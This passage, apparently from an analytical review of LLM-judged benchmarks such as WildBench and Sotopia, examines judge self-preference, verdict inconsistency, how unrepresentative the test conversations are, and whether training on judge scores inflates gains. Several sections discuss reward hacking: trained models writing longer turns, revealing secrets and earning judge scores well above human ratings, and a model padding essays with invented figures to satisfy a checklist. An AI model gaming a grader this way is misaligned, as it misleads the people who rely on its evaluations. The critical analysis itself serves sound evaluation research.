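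The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 wrote scenarios that suited its own way of negotiating, since the raters scored conversations from those same scenarios. A partial test would compare the models' scores on the 30 scenarios built from templates, for which GPT-4 only polished the wording, with their scores on the other 60. But the two sets contain different kinds of task, so a difference in scores wouldn't be conclusive.

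WildBench has a more direct conflict, because GPT-4-Turbo is the judge, one of the three baselines and a competitor. Suppose the judge gives GPT-4-Turbo's answers an undeserved b points whenever it compares them with another model's. A rival loses b against one baseline, which lowers its WB-Reward by b/3. GPT-4-Turbo gains b against the other two baselines, which raises its own WB-Reward by 2b/3. The gap between them therefore grows by

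b/3 + 2b/3 = b

GPT-4-Turbo led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 6.8 points, and a judge's preference could plausibly account for the whole lead. If ten in every hundred verdicts changed from a slight loss to a slight win, the reward would rise by ten points, and several of the preferences in Mikhailov and colleagues' study are about that large.

WB-Reward's correlation of 0.984 with Arena wouldn't reveal a judge's preference for answers like its own. GPT-4-Turbo is the only OpenAI model among the six whose scores reproduce this figure, and Arena's voters also rank it first. If its WB-Reward were ten points higher or lower, the correlation would still be about 0.97.

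WildBench uses both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to create its checklists, so the criteria depend less on one model, but GPT-4-Turbo still scores the answers against them.

### Answers that are right or wrong

A judge may favour answers from its own model family partly because it makes the same mistakes as those models. *JudgeBench* uses questions with known answers, so that verdicts don't depend on taste. For each of 350 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, Tan and colleagues paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. GPT-4o wrote both, so neither length nor style reliably showed which was wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors.

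GPT-4o chose correctly in 50.9% of cases with a simple prompt and 56.6% with the more detailed prompt from Arena-Hard. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than the researchers suggest when they describe its results as little better than random guessing. It still failed on more than two-fifths of the pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 80.9%, and current models are far stronger at such problems.

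Judges had particular trouble with errors like their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o but on only 44.8% of a second set it had written itself. Judges also picked the right answer about as often as they solved the problem themselves. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Coding was an exception, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but chose the correct solution in only 64.3% of the pairs.

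In WildBench, the judge writes an analysis before its verdict, which should help a person catch such errors. However, a convincing analysis is weak evidence of a good verdict, because a judge can also write one for a wrong verdict. When a judge disagreed with the annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, people who read only its explanation could identify the judge's choice in 87% of cases and the annotators' choice in 2%.

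### How often a verdict changes

Commercial models can give different verdicts on the same input even at a temperature of 0, the setting Sotopia's judge uses. Ayyagari gave four judges the same comparisons ten times at that setting. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on 4.9% of verdicts, compared with 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Small differences in how a provider's servers process requests may be the cause, but he didn't test this.

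The changes in verdict are concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of all comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-4o-mini, whose flip rate was 0% on some questions and 46% on another.

Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, three and five models were the same in every run, but with Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. For models ranked next to each other, the limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty than the judge's inconsistency.

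Changing the judge has a larger effect. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 13 of 45 pairs of models differently. Only Gemini ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, while three Claude judges preferred Qwen. This may be self-preference, but some answers were cut off, and the judges may have penalised that differently. On AlpacaEval, the judges agreed much more closely, with Kendall correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

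A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank scientific surveys by how well they were structured. GPT-5.2 matched the experts' preferences 42% of the time with a basic prompt, 72% with a rubric and 15% with both a rubric and reference material. The surveys were far longer than typical WildBench answers, so the prompt may affect accuracy less on WildBench. Still, a researcher who rewrites a judge's prompt can't assume that its accuracy will stay the same.

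### Would more judges help?

When Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as WildBench judges, the choice of judge had little effect on the final ranking. They give no correlations or scores for this trial, so it is hard to tell how similar the results were.

Even if the three agreed perfectly, any biases they share would go undetected. Among the 12 judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, the best five agreed with one another more than with people. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. A majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge.

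Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority vote of 17 judges differed from the human verdict on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Some of these differences are probably matters of taste, since another visitor to the site might have sided with the judges, and adding similar judges won't resolve them.

A mixed panel is more useful against judges' preference for their own model family, because each judge favours a different one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that a vote among judges from five families reduced this preference. WildBench's trial could have tested this too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all had models on the leaderboard. If each company's models ranked equally well under all three judges, that would be good evidence against favouritism.

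## Do the test conversations represent real ones?

Even a judge without these biases could give misleading scores if the conversations it grades don't resemble real ones. Sotopia's conversations are usually between two language models. WildBench's requests come from real people, but they all used one free service in 2023 and 2024, and they never replied to the answers that WildBench grades.

### One writer or two

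Researchers often simulate a conversation by having one model write every character's lines. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) used Sotopia's scenarios to test how this affects the results. It compared three set-ups, with 450 conversations per model in each, and used GPT-4 to score how far the characters reached their goals. The two models tested are now obsolete, but the experiment is still the clearest of its kind.

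| Set-up | What the writer of each line knows | Goal score, GPT-3.5 | Goal score, Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole script | Both characters' goals and secrets | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Two players, shared information | Both characters' goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Two players, private information (normal Sotopia) | Its own goal and secret | 6.95 | 7.49 |

For Mixtral, sharing the information accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap between the top and bottom rows. For GPT-3.5, it accounts for only 0.50 of the 1.49-point gap, and the rest appears only when one model writes both parts.

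A scenario about two strangers at a party shows why a single writer looks so successful. Each stranger has a list of friends, and the two must find out whether they share one without simply listing names. The single writer can see both lists. In one script, a character soon asks "do you know Jacob?", naming the shared friend. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a single-writer script, compared with 39% when two players had private information.

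In the bargaining scenarios, 94% of the single-writer scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of the conversations between players with private information, who tended to leave once a deal looked unlikely. Players with shared information matched the single writer in the search for a friend, but not in bargaining, where knowing the seller's target doesn't make the seller accept less.

GPT-4 was right to give the scripts high goal scores, since the characters did find their friend and sell their goods.

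Human raters also found the single-writer scripts more natural, even though the information in that set-up was less realistic. One reason was that the two players were long-winded. This difference did not show up in GPT-4's believability scores, which averaged 9.35 for GPT-3.5's characters in both set-ups, although believability also covers whether a character acts in line with its profile.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 single-writer scripts and had it play with private information again. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and raters no longer found its conversations significantly less natural. But its share of successful sales rose from 30% to 93%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to an agreeable style rather than better bargaining. It barely improved at finding the shared friend, because guessing a name early only works for someone who has seen both lists.

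This experiment supports Sotopia's design, which keeps goals private. It doesn't show that Sotopia's conversations resemble human ones, because no people played the same scenarios for comparison. The experiment is mainly a warning about other simulations, whose makers don't always report what information each character had. For one well-known simulation, the researchers had to read the program's code to find out.

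### Models in place of people

Even with private information, models don't talk like people. In the 2023 tests on Sotopia-hard, GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, while people used 16.8. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 overly helpful.

The GPT-4 judge gave GPT-4 9.25 for believability in these conversations and the people it talked to 9.15. That gap is too small to mean anything, and the people may have stuck less closely to their assigned characters. But GPT-4 used almost three times as many words as the people did, and a measure of natural behaviour should reflect that difference.

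GPT-4's scores also agreed less with human raters' scores on most dimensions when people played the characters. For believability, the correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.45 when models played them. At 0.27, GPT-4's scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the raters' scores. A company using Sotopia to train sales staff could therefore justify relying on the goal score, but it would have little basis for telling an employee that they had seemed unnatural or learned too little about the customer. Comparisons between people and models on the overall score are also less reliable, because that score includes these weaker dimensions.

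The lower agreement may not mean that GPT-4 is worse at judging people. The human players did only the hard tasks, and correlations tend to fall when scores vary less. Either way, GPT-4 needs a new check before anyone uses it to grade people.

### Evasions, interruptions and misunderstandings

People in real conversations dodge questions, wander off the subject and misunderstand one another. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reproduce this. Its benchmark, CoCoEval, uses 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. A model is given a summary and the previous 30 turns, then writes the next 30 for all the participants. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, counts ten kinds of awkward behaviour in the model's version and in what the people said.

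These are some of the average counts per 30 turns, with GPT-4.1 writing one turn at a time:

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
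| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 were also much smoother than people. Asking for more realism didn't help. When the researchers listed the ten behaviours and told GPT-4.1 to match how often they occurred in the earlier turns, its consistency score fell from 8.2 to 1.3 out of 10, while real conversations scored 5.2. When it wrote all 30 turns at once, the same instructions made almost no difference, and it scored 9.3.

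The trained version of GPT-4.1 is the most worrying case for Sotopia. It scored 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration, almost exactly the same as people, yet it repeated itself five times as often as they did. In one simulated meeting, the participants did little but agree with each other, with replies like "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". Sotopia-Eval also scores whole conversations, so two conversations with little in common could get the same believability score.

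Five doctoral students checked the judge. On the two overall scores, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Its counts were less accurate. Across 36 conversations, it counted 12 interruptions where the students counted an average of 33.4, and 42 unclear statements where they counted an average of 9.8. The figure of 1.35 unclear statements for people is therefore probably much too high, and the figure for interruptions is probably too low. But the judge found no unclear statements in GPT-4.1's conversations, even though it tends to overcount them, so the difference between people and the model is probably real.

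The repetition counts are also flawed because, in two of the six sets of transcripts, the researchers first had o4-mini remove fillers and unnecessary repetition, which makes people seem less repetitive than they were. But the trained model also repeated itself far more than people did in the committee meetings, where the researchers hadn't done this (2.70 times, compared with 0.18).

Most of these meetings had more than two participants, and nobody had a secret goal, so the numbers don't apply directly to Sotopia. Kamoi and colleagues also didn't test whether awkward partners lower a model's scores. Such partners probably would in some scenarios. For example, a buyer who asks whether $80 is acceptable has an easier job if the seller always answers clearly than if the seller says "maybe" and changes the subject.

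### Feelings that nobody mentions

A transcript can also leave out how the participants felt. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses data from 25 older adults who chatted with a robot in Swedish and then rated the experience. Five language models read translated transcripts and answered the same rating questions from the robot's point of view.

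The models' ratings of how much each person enjoyed the conversation correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to rate people as more comfortable the stranger they had found the conversation. Seven people said they had enjoyed it a lot and found it very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. The models gave nearly the same ratings when asked again, so repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

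A negative correlation this strong is suspicious, because scoring a question in the wrong direction would also produce one. The researchers' control test doesn't settle whether that happened. They report that strangeness ratings for invented conversations ran in exactly the opposite order to friendliness. If these were raw ratings, that result is expected, since a hostile conversation should seem stranger than a happy one.

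A small live test, in which four lab members talked to a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, is easier to interpret. The model missed unease that people didn't voice. Two of them discussed consciousness with it and afterwards rated the strangeness at 5 out of 5, while the model rated it at 1. The model did respond to what people said, lowering its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 when another person told it "I don't want to talk to you".

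The same could happen in Sotopia when people play the characters. A seller might politely accept $85 for the chair and privately decide never to deal with that neighbour again. The judge and the human raters would both miss this because they read the same transcript, so high agreement between them can't show that a relationship score is right. Lockwood and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the participants' own, which is a better check for feelings.

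### Who wrote WildBench's requests

WildBench takes its requests from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, collected in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded anonymously. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, they offered this access through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations.

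Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) that such collections lean towards technical users, because people had to seek out an unusual way of reaching a chatbot. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows another sign of unusual users, a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

WildBench's filters narrow the group further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English conversations among WildChat's 1,039,785, so keeping only English removes 54%. The five-turn limit probably removes far fewer, since the average conversation has about 2.5 turns, but it excludes all the long ones, such as those in which someone spends an evening revising a short story.

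Lin and colleagues dropped requests that three models all rated as easy. A message such as "my sister isn't speaking to me, what should I write to her?" might be dropped because it needs little specialist knowledge, although a tactful answer is hard to write. The researchers don't report checking whether models did well on the dropped requests.

### How people use chatbots now

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who used OpenAI's own data on ChatGPT messages up to June 2025. Practical guidance made up 29% of messages. Searching for information had grown from 14% to 24%, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, whereas two of the five groups in which WildBench reports its results are coding, and maths and data analysis.

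This matters because a different mix of requests can reverse a ranking. These are WB-Scores from September 2024:

| Model | Information and advice | Creative tasks | Coding | Maths and data | Reasoning and planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Coder | 40.0 | 40.8 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| Command-R-Plus | 49.2 | 52.6 | 28.4 | 23.5 | 41.9 | 36.8 |

DeepSeek-V2-Coder is almost nine points ahead of Command-R-Plus overall, but based on the scores from WildBench's judge, Command-R-Plus would be the better choice for someone who mainly wants information, advice and help with writing.

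People also talk to chatbots more personally than they used to. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, dating up to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or opinions, or just chatted, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more. WildBench has no category for these conversations, and a judge using a checklist of requirements would have little to assess in them.

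That sample isn't typical either, since everyone in it did small paid jobs online and two-thirds were men. United Nations University reports that only 1.9% of messages in the OpenAI data were about relationships and personal reflection. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but neither gives a reliable share for all chatbot users.

A direct comparison of WildChat with wider use would help, but the closest one has two problems. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations were more work-oriented than ChatGPT use worldwide, but the difference could come from WildChat or from Australia. The data also run to July 2025, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards because of huge, unexplained spikes in the daily count. WildBench's current tasks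 are older than that, but anyone updating them from the newer data would have to deal with the spikes.

### Histories that never react

When a WildBench task includes earlier messages, those messages are fixed. In the spreadsheet example, the tested model takes over from a chatbot that has twice given the user a broken formula. This is a fair test of whether a model can fix another chatbot's mistakes. But a model that would have given a working formula the first time gets no credit for it, even though the user would then never have complained. The histories therefore contain the kinds of problems that chatbots had in 2023 and 2024.

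WildBench also ends each conversation after the tested model's reply, which penalises clarifying questions. Suppose a model responds to the request for a G20 essay by asking which period of Indian history the user has in mind. A real user might answer briefly and get a better essay. In WildBench, nobody answers, and the reply fails almost every item on the checklist. A model that guesses will usually score higher, even if the guess is wrong.

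Another model could play the user and reply, but Kamoi and colleagues' results suggest that it would be too easy to deal with. They took 25 long conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4.1 write the person's side of the next 30 turns. On average, the real users persistently disagreed 0.92 times, compared with 0.20 for the simulated users. The real users also contradicted themselves 0.52 times and misunderstood something 0.48 times, while the simulated users never did either. A fixed history at least preserves what a confused or stubborn person wrote.

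### Why not use real conversations?

The best argument for artificial tests is that they make comparisons fair. WildBench gives every model the same 1,024 requests. In ordinary use, one chatbot may attract programmers and another students, so one could have more satisfied users just because their requests are easier. Sotopia's designers also wrote the buyer's goal, so they know that the buyer wants to pay $80. Real buyers rarely write down their goals, so it is hard to tell whether paying $85 was a success.

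Real conversations are also private. In the OpenAI study, programs sorted about 1.1 million conversations, and Harvard's summary quotes the researchers as saying that they never saw users' messages. That protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the sorting or turning the messages into a test. Lin and colleagues note that Arena doesn't publish its data either, and argue that requests from other real users on the web are the best available substitute. WildBench's requests are more varied than those in Arena-Hard, where more than 57% are about coding, or AlpacaEval, where over 20 of the 805 ask for recipes.

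A test of difficult requests doesn't have to be typical, because someone choosing a model for hard problems learns little from how it handles easy ones. WildBench is therefore defensible as a test of difficult tasks. But Lin and colleagues' description of its mix of tasks as "natural" is hard to justify, since they removed the easy requests and people's habits have changed since 2024.

Donated conversations, like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, could supply newer requests. But they show only how ChatGPT answered, so comparing models would mean sending each person's messages to other models. The later messages would still be replies to ChatGPT, so the problem of fixed histories would return.

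## Do the scores hold up when models are trained on them?

A judge's score is usually the cheapest way to tell good conversations from bad when training a chatbot. Researchers train the model on the conversations the judge rated highest, or reward it for replies the judge scores highly. In two studies of training on Sotopia, people scored the same models as the judge, and their scores rose only about half as much, so the training did improve the models, but by less than the judge's scores suggested.

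### Why a score can rise faster than quality

Suppose a judge's goal score J is the quality Q that people would see plus an error E. If the errors are unrelated to quality, picking conversations by their score gives

gain in Q = r² × gain in J

where r is the correlation between J and Q. For goals in Sotopia, r was 0.71 in 2023, so r² is about 0.5. Conversations that score two points above average would then be only about one point better.

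Random errors do little lasting harm, because they don't consistently reward anything the model can learn to repeat. In new conversations, the judge's score and the human score should both be about one point higher. Errors with a pattern are worse, because the model can learn to take advantage of them. If the judge gives the buyer of the antique chair an extra point for announcing that both sides are happy, conversations with that announcement are more likely to be picked for training. The model then learns to make the announcement, and its score goes up in every later sale, whatever the price.

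Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and gets a reward for each, is a harder test of the judge because the model can discover habits that were rare in the original conversations. Nobody has compared the judge's scores with people's on those habits. Rewards based on game results don't depend on the judge's preferences, but a model may then learn to exploit the rules of the game.

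### Training on GPT-4's favourite conversations

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in five steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote new tasks based on short prompts from collections of social situations. Nobody edited the tasks, and none of them overlapped with the test tasks. Each round of training used 100.
2. GPT-4 played both characters in ten conversations per task, with a different pair of characters each time.
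3. GPT-4 scored how far each character had reached its goal. The researchers kept at least the two best conversations per character for every task, so that difficult tasks stayed in the training data.
4. Mistral-7B learned to imitate GPT-4's turns in these conversations.
5. The resulting model talked to itself, GPT-4 scored those conversations too, and the model trained on the best fifth.

GPT-4 wrote the tasks, supplied the examples, chose among them and graded the final test. In that test, each model played the hard tasks with GPT-3.5 as its partner. Two people also rated each of 28 conversations per model without knowing which model played which character. The researchers replaced ratings when the two disagreed strongly, which happened in about 20% of cases.

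| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained only on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained only to imitate GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The fully trained model scored 0.18 points below GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge and 0.96 points below it when people were. Training raised the model's score from GPT-4 by 2.46 points and its score from people by 1.40, or 57% as much.

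Most of the exaggeration appeared when the model learned to imitate GPT-4, which raised its score from the GPT-4 judge by 1.57 points but its score from people by only 0.66. Training it next on its own best conversations raised the two scores by 0.89 and 0.74, so people confirmed most of that gain. GPT-4 may give higher scores to conversations in its own style, but it scored its own play only 0.64 points higher than people did, so that can't easily explain the whole difference.

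These numbers are rough because there were only 28 conversations per model. The trained model's gain in the goal scores people gave narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the sample is also too small to establish that it was worse than GPT-4 (p = 0.21).

Human raters did confirm other improvements. Their scores for the model rose from 5.25 to 7.30 for believability, from −0.64 to 1.27 for relationship, from −1.57 to −0.46 for social rules, and from 1.04 to 1.95 overall. All four gains were significant, even though the researchers had selected conversations only by goal score.

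The partner's scores suggest how the model changed. People gave GPT-3.5 an average goal score of 5.55 when it talked to the fully trained model, which got 4.29. When GPT-3.5 talked to GPT-4, it got 3.64 and GPT-4 got 5.25. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the partner's higher score as a sign that the two sides reached agreements that suited both. The trained model may also have given in more easily, and a judge could mistake a friendly ending for success.

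GPT-4 also seemed worse at telling good conversations from bad ones when it scored the trained model. The correlation between its goal scores and people's was 0.76 for the original Mistral-7B (approximate 95% interval 0.54 to 0.88) and 0.58 for the fully trained version (0.26 to 0.78). These intervals are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance.

On the full set of tasks, which people didn't rate, GPT-4 gave the trained model a goal score of 7.62, the same as its own. But GPT-4's own seven scores in that comparison match the 2023 averages to two decimal places, so the researchers probably copied them. Those averages cover several partners, while the trained model's only partner was GPT-3.5.

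### Rewards for single utterances

A conversation's final score doesn't show which lines helped. In a successful chair sale, the buyer's offer may have mattered a lot and a remark about the weather not at all. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o read whole conversations and rate how much each utterance contributed. The reward for an utterance is

r = G × A

where G is the conversation's goal score and A is the utterance's contribution, between 0 and 1. If the buyer's goal score is 9, a decisive offer with A = 1 earns 9 and the remark about the weather earns 0. In a failed sale with a goal score of 3, an equally important offer earns 3.

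The researchers did the same for relationships and knowledge, put all three rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them. They then trained a small reward model to predict this average from the conversation so far, because nobody knows during training how a new conversation will end. Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained to imitate GPT-4o, wrote 16 possible replies at each point in a conversation, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

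Reinforcement learning improved the goal score only when GPT-4o had read the whole conversation before rating utterances. With GPT-4o as judge, the imitation-trained model scored 6.76 on the hard tasks. Reinforcement learning on ratings of this kind raised the score to 7.81, but the score was 6.69 when GPT-4o had seen only the earlier turns.

Training on the relationship score alone gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from training on the goal score alone. Perhaps characters who get on well also reach their goals more often. GPT-4o's general impression of a conversation could also be raising both scores, which would be an effect of the scoring method.

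The researchers tried several combinations of rewards, and the final one scored highest. Giving one of the three rewards double weight produced goal scores between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth reward produced 6.30. Some of the 7.81 may be luck, because the researchers chose the winner on the same benchmark they used for the final comparison.

### Was it reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising a reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues say their gains do not come from it, because the goal score rose with every partner and every judge they tried, and with human raters. These are the results for the hard tasks:

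| What changed | Imitation only | Sotopia-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner: GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Partner: Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| Partner: DeepSeek-v3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Partner: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |
| Judge: GPT-4 | 6.76 | 8.25 | 1.49 |
| Judge: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 7.35 | 1.29 |
| Judge: DeepSeek-v3 | 6.83 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 8.05 | 0.86 |

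GPT-4o was the judge in the first four rows, and the imitation-trained model was the partner in the last four. The gains depend heavily on the partner. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, the goal score barely rose, and the average of all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

The judges agree much better, so the model hasn't just learned GPT-4o's quirks. It could still have learned something that all the judges rate higher than people do.

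Four annotators from the researchers' own team rated goals in 28 conversations per model, with two annotators for each conversation. They didn't know which training method had produced which character. The results have three columns, to which the last column below adds the difference between the judge's score and people's:

| Training method | GPT-4o | Human | Correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
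| Sotopia-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 | 1.41 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 | 1.92 |

GPT-4o gave an average goal score of 7.81, and people gave an average of 5.89. The 7.81 matches the score for the full hard set of 140 conversations, so it probably isn't limited to the 28 that people rated. Yu and colleagues don't define the 0.866, but it appears to be the correlation between GPT-4o's goal scores and people's across conversations.

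A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's and still be too high on average. If a judge gave every conversation exactly two points more than people did, the correlation would be 1. GPT-4o seems to have ranked the final model's conversations well but scored them nearly two points higher than people did. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strictest of the five judges, averaged 1.46 points higher than people.

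The final model scored 0.97 points higher than one trained with Sotopia-π's method when the judge rated them, and 0.48 higher when people did. The researchers also credit the two extra rewards with a substantial improvement, but the final model's lead over a model rewarded for goals alone was 0.60 points with the judge and only 0.09 with people.

The final model also wrote longer turns, averaging 76.5 words, compared with 37.2 after imitation alone. Its conversations averaged 19.6 turns, close to the limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model had not collapsed into short, repetitive replies. But training could also have lengthened the turns if the judge favored longer replies, and people playing Sotopia's hard tasks in 2023 averaged 16.8 words per turn. On the full set of tasks, the judge's score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61, so the model apparently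 revealed more of what it was supposed to hide.

The claim that there was no reward hacking is therefore too strong. People also scored the model higher than one trained with the older method, so it hadn't merely learned to exploit GPT-4o's scoring. But about half of the gain over that method in GPT-4o's scores, and most of the gain from the extra rewards, was absent from people's scores. The claim that the model surpassed GPT-4o as a player has the same problem. With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the model led 7.17 to 6.97, a gap far smaller than the judge's overestimate.

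### AMPO and SocialRL

AMPO, a training method from Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of how long a model should think before it speaks, includes two protections against gaming the judge. Qwen2.5-72B gives the rewards during training, while a different model, GPT-4o, judges the final test. The researchers also added a length penalty because early versions of the model wrote longer answers without using better strategies.

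Qwen2.5-72B estimates the character's progress towards its goal, out of 10, before and after each reply. A rise from 6 to 8 covers half of the remaining distance and earns a reward of 0.75. The program then multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the reply's length. With the standard settings, a reply of 175 tokens or fewer earns the full reward, one of 250 tokens earns half, and one of 325 tokens or more earns nothing.

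Without the penalty, average output rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, including the model's private reasoning. GPT-4o's goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56, so longer output doesn't always lead to a higher score from a judge.

AMPO scored higher than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with each of three language models as the judge. On the hard tasks, it led by 0.41 points with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.14 with Llama-3.1-70B. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had compared the Claude and Llama judges with human raters on Sotopia, so they treat those two results only as supplementary evidence.

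Three human annotators also compared AMPO's conversations with those from three other training methods, and AMPO did better on goals, relationships and material benefits. Comparisons like these show which model people prefer, but not whether the judge exaggerates the size of the improvement.

NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, provides a better check. It measures profits and wins instead of relying on a judge's ratings, and the models weren't trained on it. In a buying and selling game against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B won 38.1% of the time before training and 54.6% after AMPO, and its average profit rose from 11.90 to 17.94. At least some of what it learned was real bargaining skill. But training with GRPO also raised its win rate to 52.6% and its average profit to 16.75, so most of the improvement came from what the two training methods share.

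SocialRL, a 2026 method from a different team led by another Wang, trains models on whole conversations. After each turn, a reward model writes yes-or-no criteria for it and checks the reply against them. The model being trained also gets a reward for the outcome at the end of the conversation. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 percentage points in goal achievement across four benchmarks, with Sotopia's ten-point scores converted to percentages.

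Gains varied widely around the average. On 259 new scenarios based on Sotopia-π's data, Gemma-3-4B gained 21.8 percentage points, from 30.5% to 52.3%, while the other three models gained about seven points on average. On AgentSense, a separate benchmark with scenes from film and television scripts, Gemma again gained 21.8 points, but Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%.

People checked SocialRL's judges on 100 conversations, and the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for changes in the relationship. These correlations are excellent, but they don't measure how much better people thought the models had become. In Sotopia-RL, there was an overestimate of almost two points despite a correlation of 0.866.

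All four studies used human raters. In Sotopia-π and Sotopia-RL, people scored the trained models, so readers can compare the gains in the judge's scores with the gains in human scores. AMPO's raters chose between models, and SocialRL's raters checked the judges.

### Chat models tuned on preferences

WildBench's best-known case involves SimPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. A version of Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO beat the much larger Llama-3-70B on AlpacaEval but lost to it on WildBench.

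The reversal shows that a lead on one judged benchmark may not carry over to another, but it doesn't prove that SimPO trained the model to exploit a judge's preferences. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 models as judges, so a preference shared by those judges could raise the score on both. The smaller model may instead have become good at the easier requests that are more common in AlpacaEval. People would have to compare the two models' answers to the same requests to find out whether the judges overrated it.

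A SimPO-trained version of Gemma-2-9B later dropped seven places under WildBench's length correction. The drop is consistent with training that favoured longer answers, but the correction can also remove deserved wins.

Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena training data is a clearer case of tuning towards a benchmark, because the extra data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard. But an LLM judge picked the winners, so people may not have seen the same improvement.

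Developers could also train directly on WildBench's grades, since its tasks, checklists and judging prompts are public. The G20 essay's checklist doesn't cover whether the data is correct, so a model rewarded for satisfying it could learn to fill essays with invented trade figures. Its score would keep rising as long as the judge didn't detect them.
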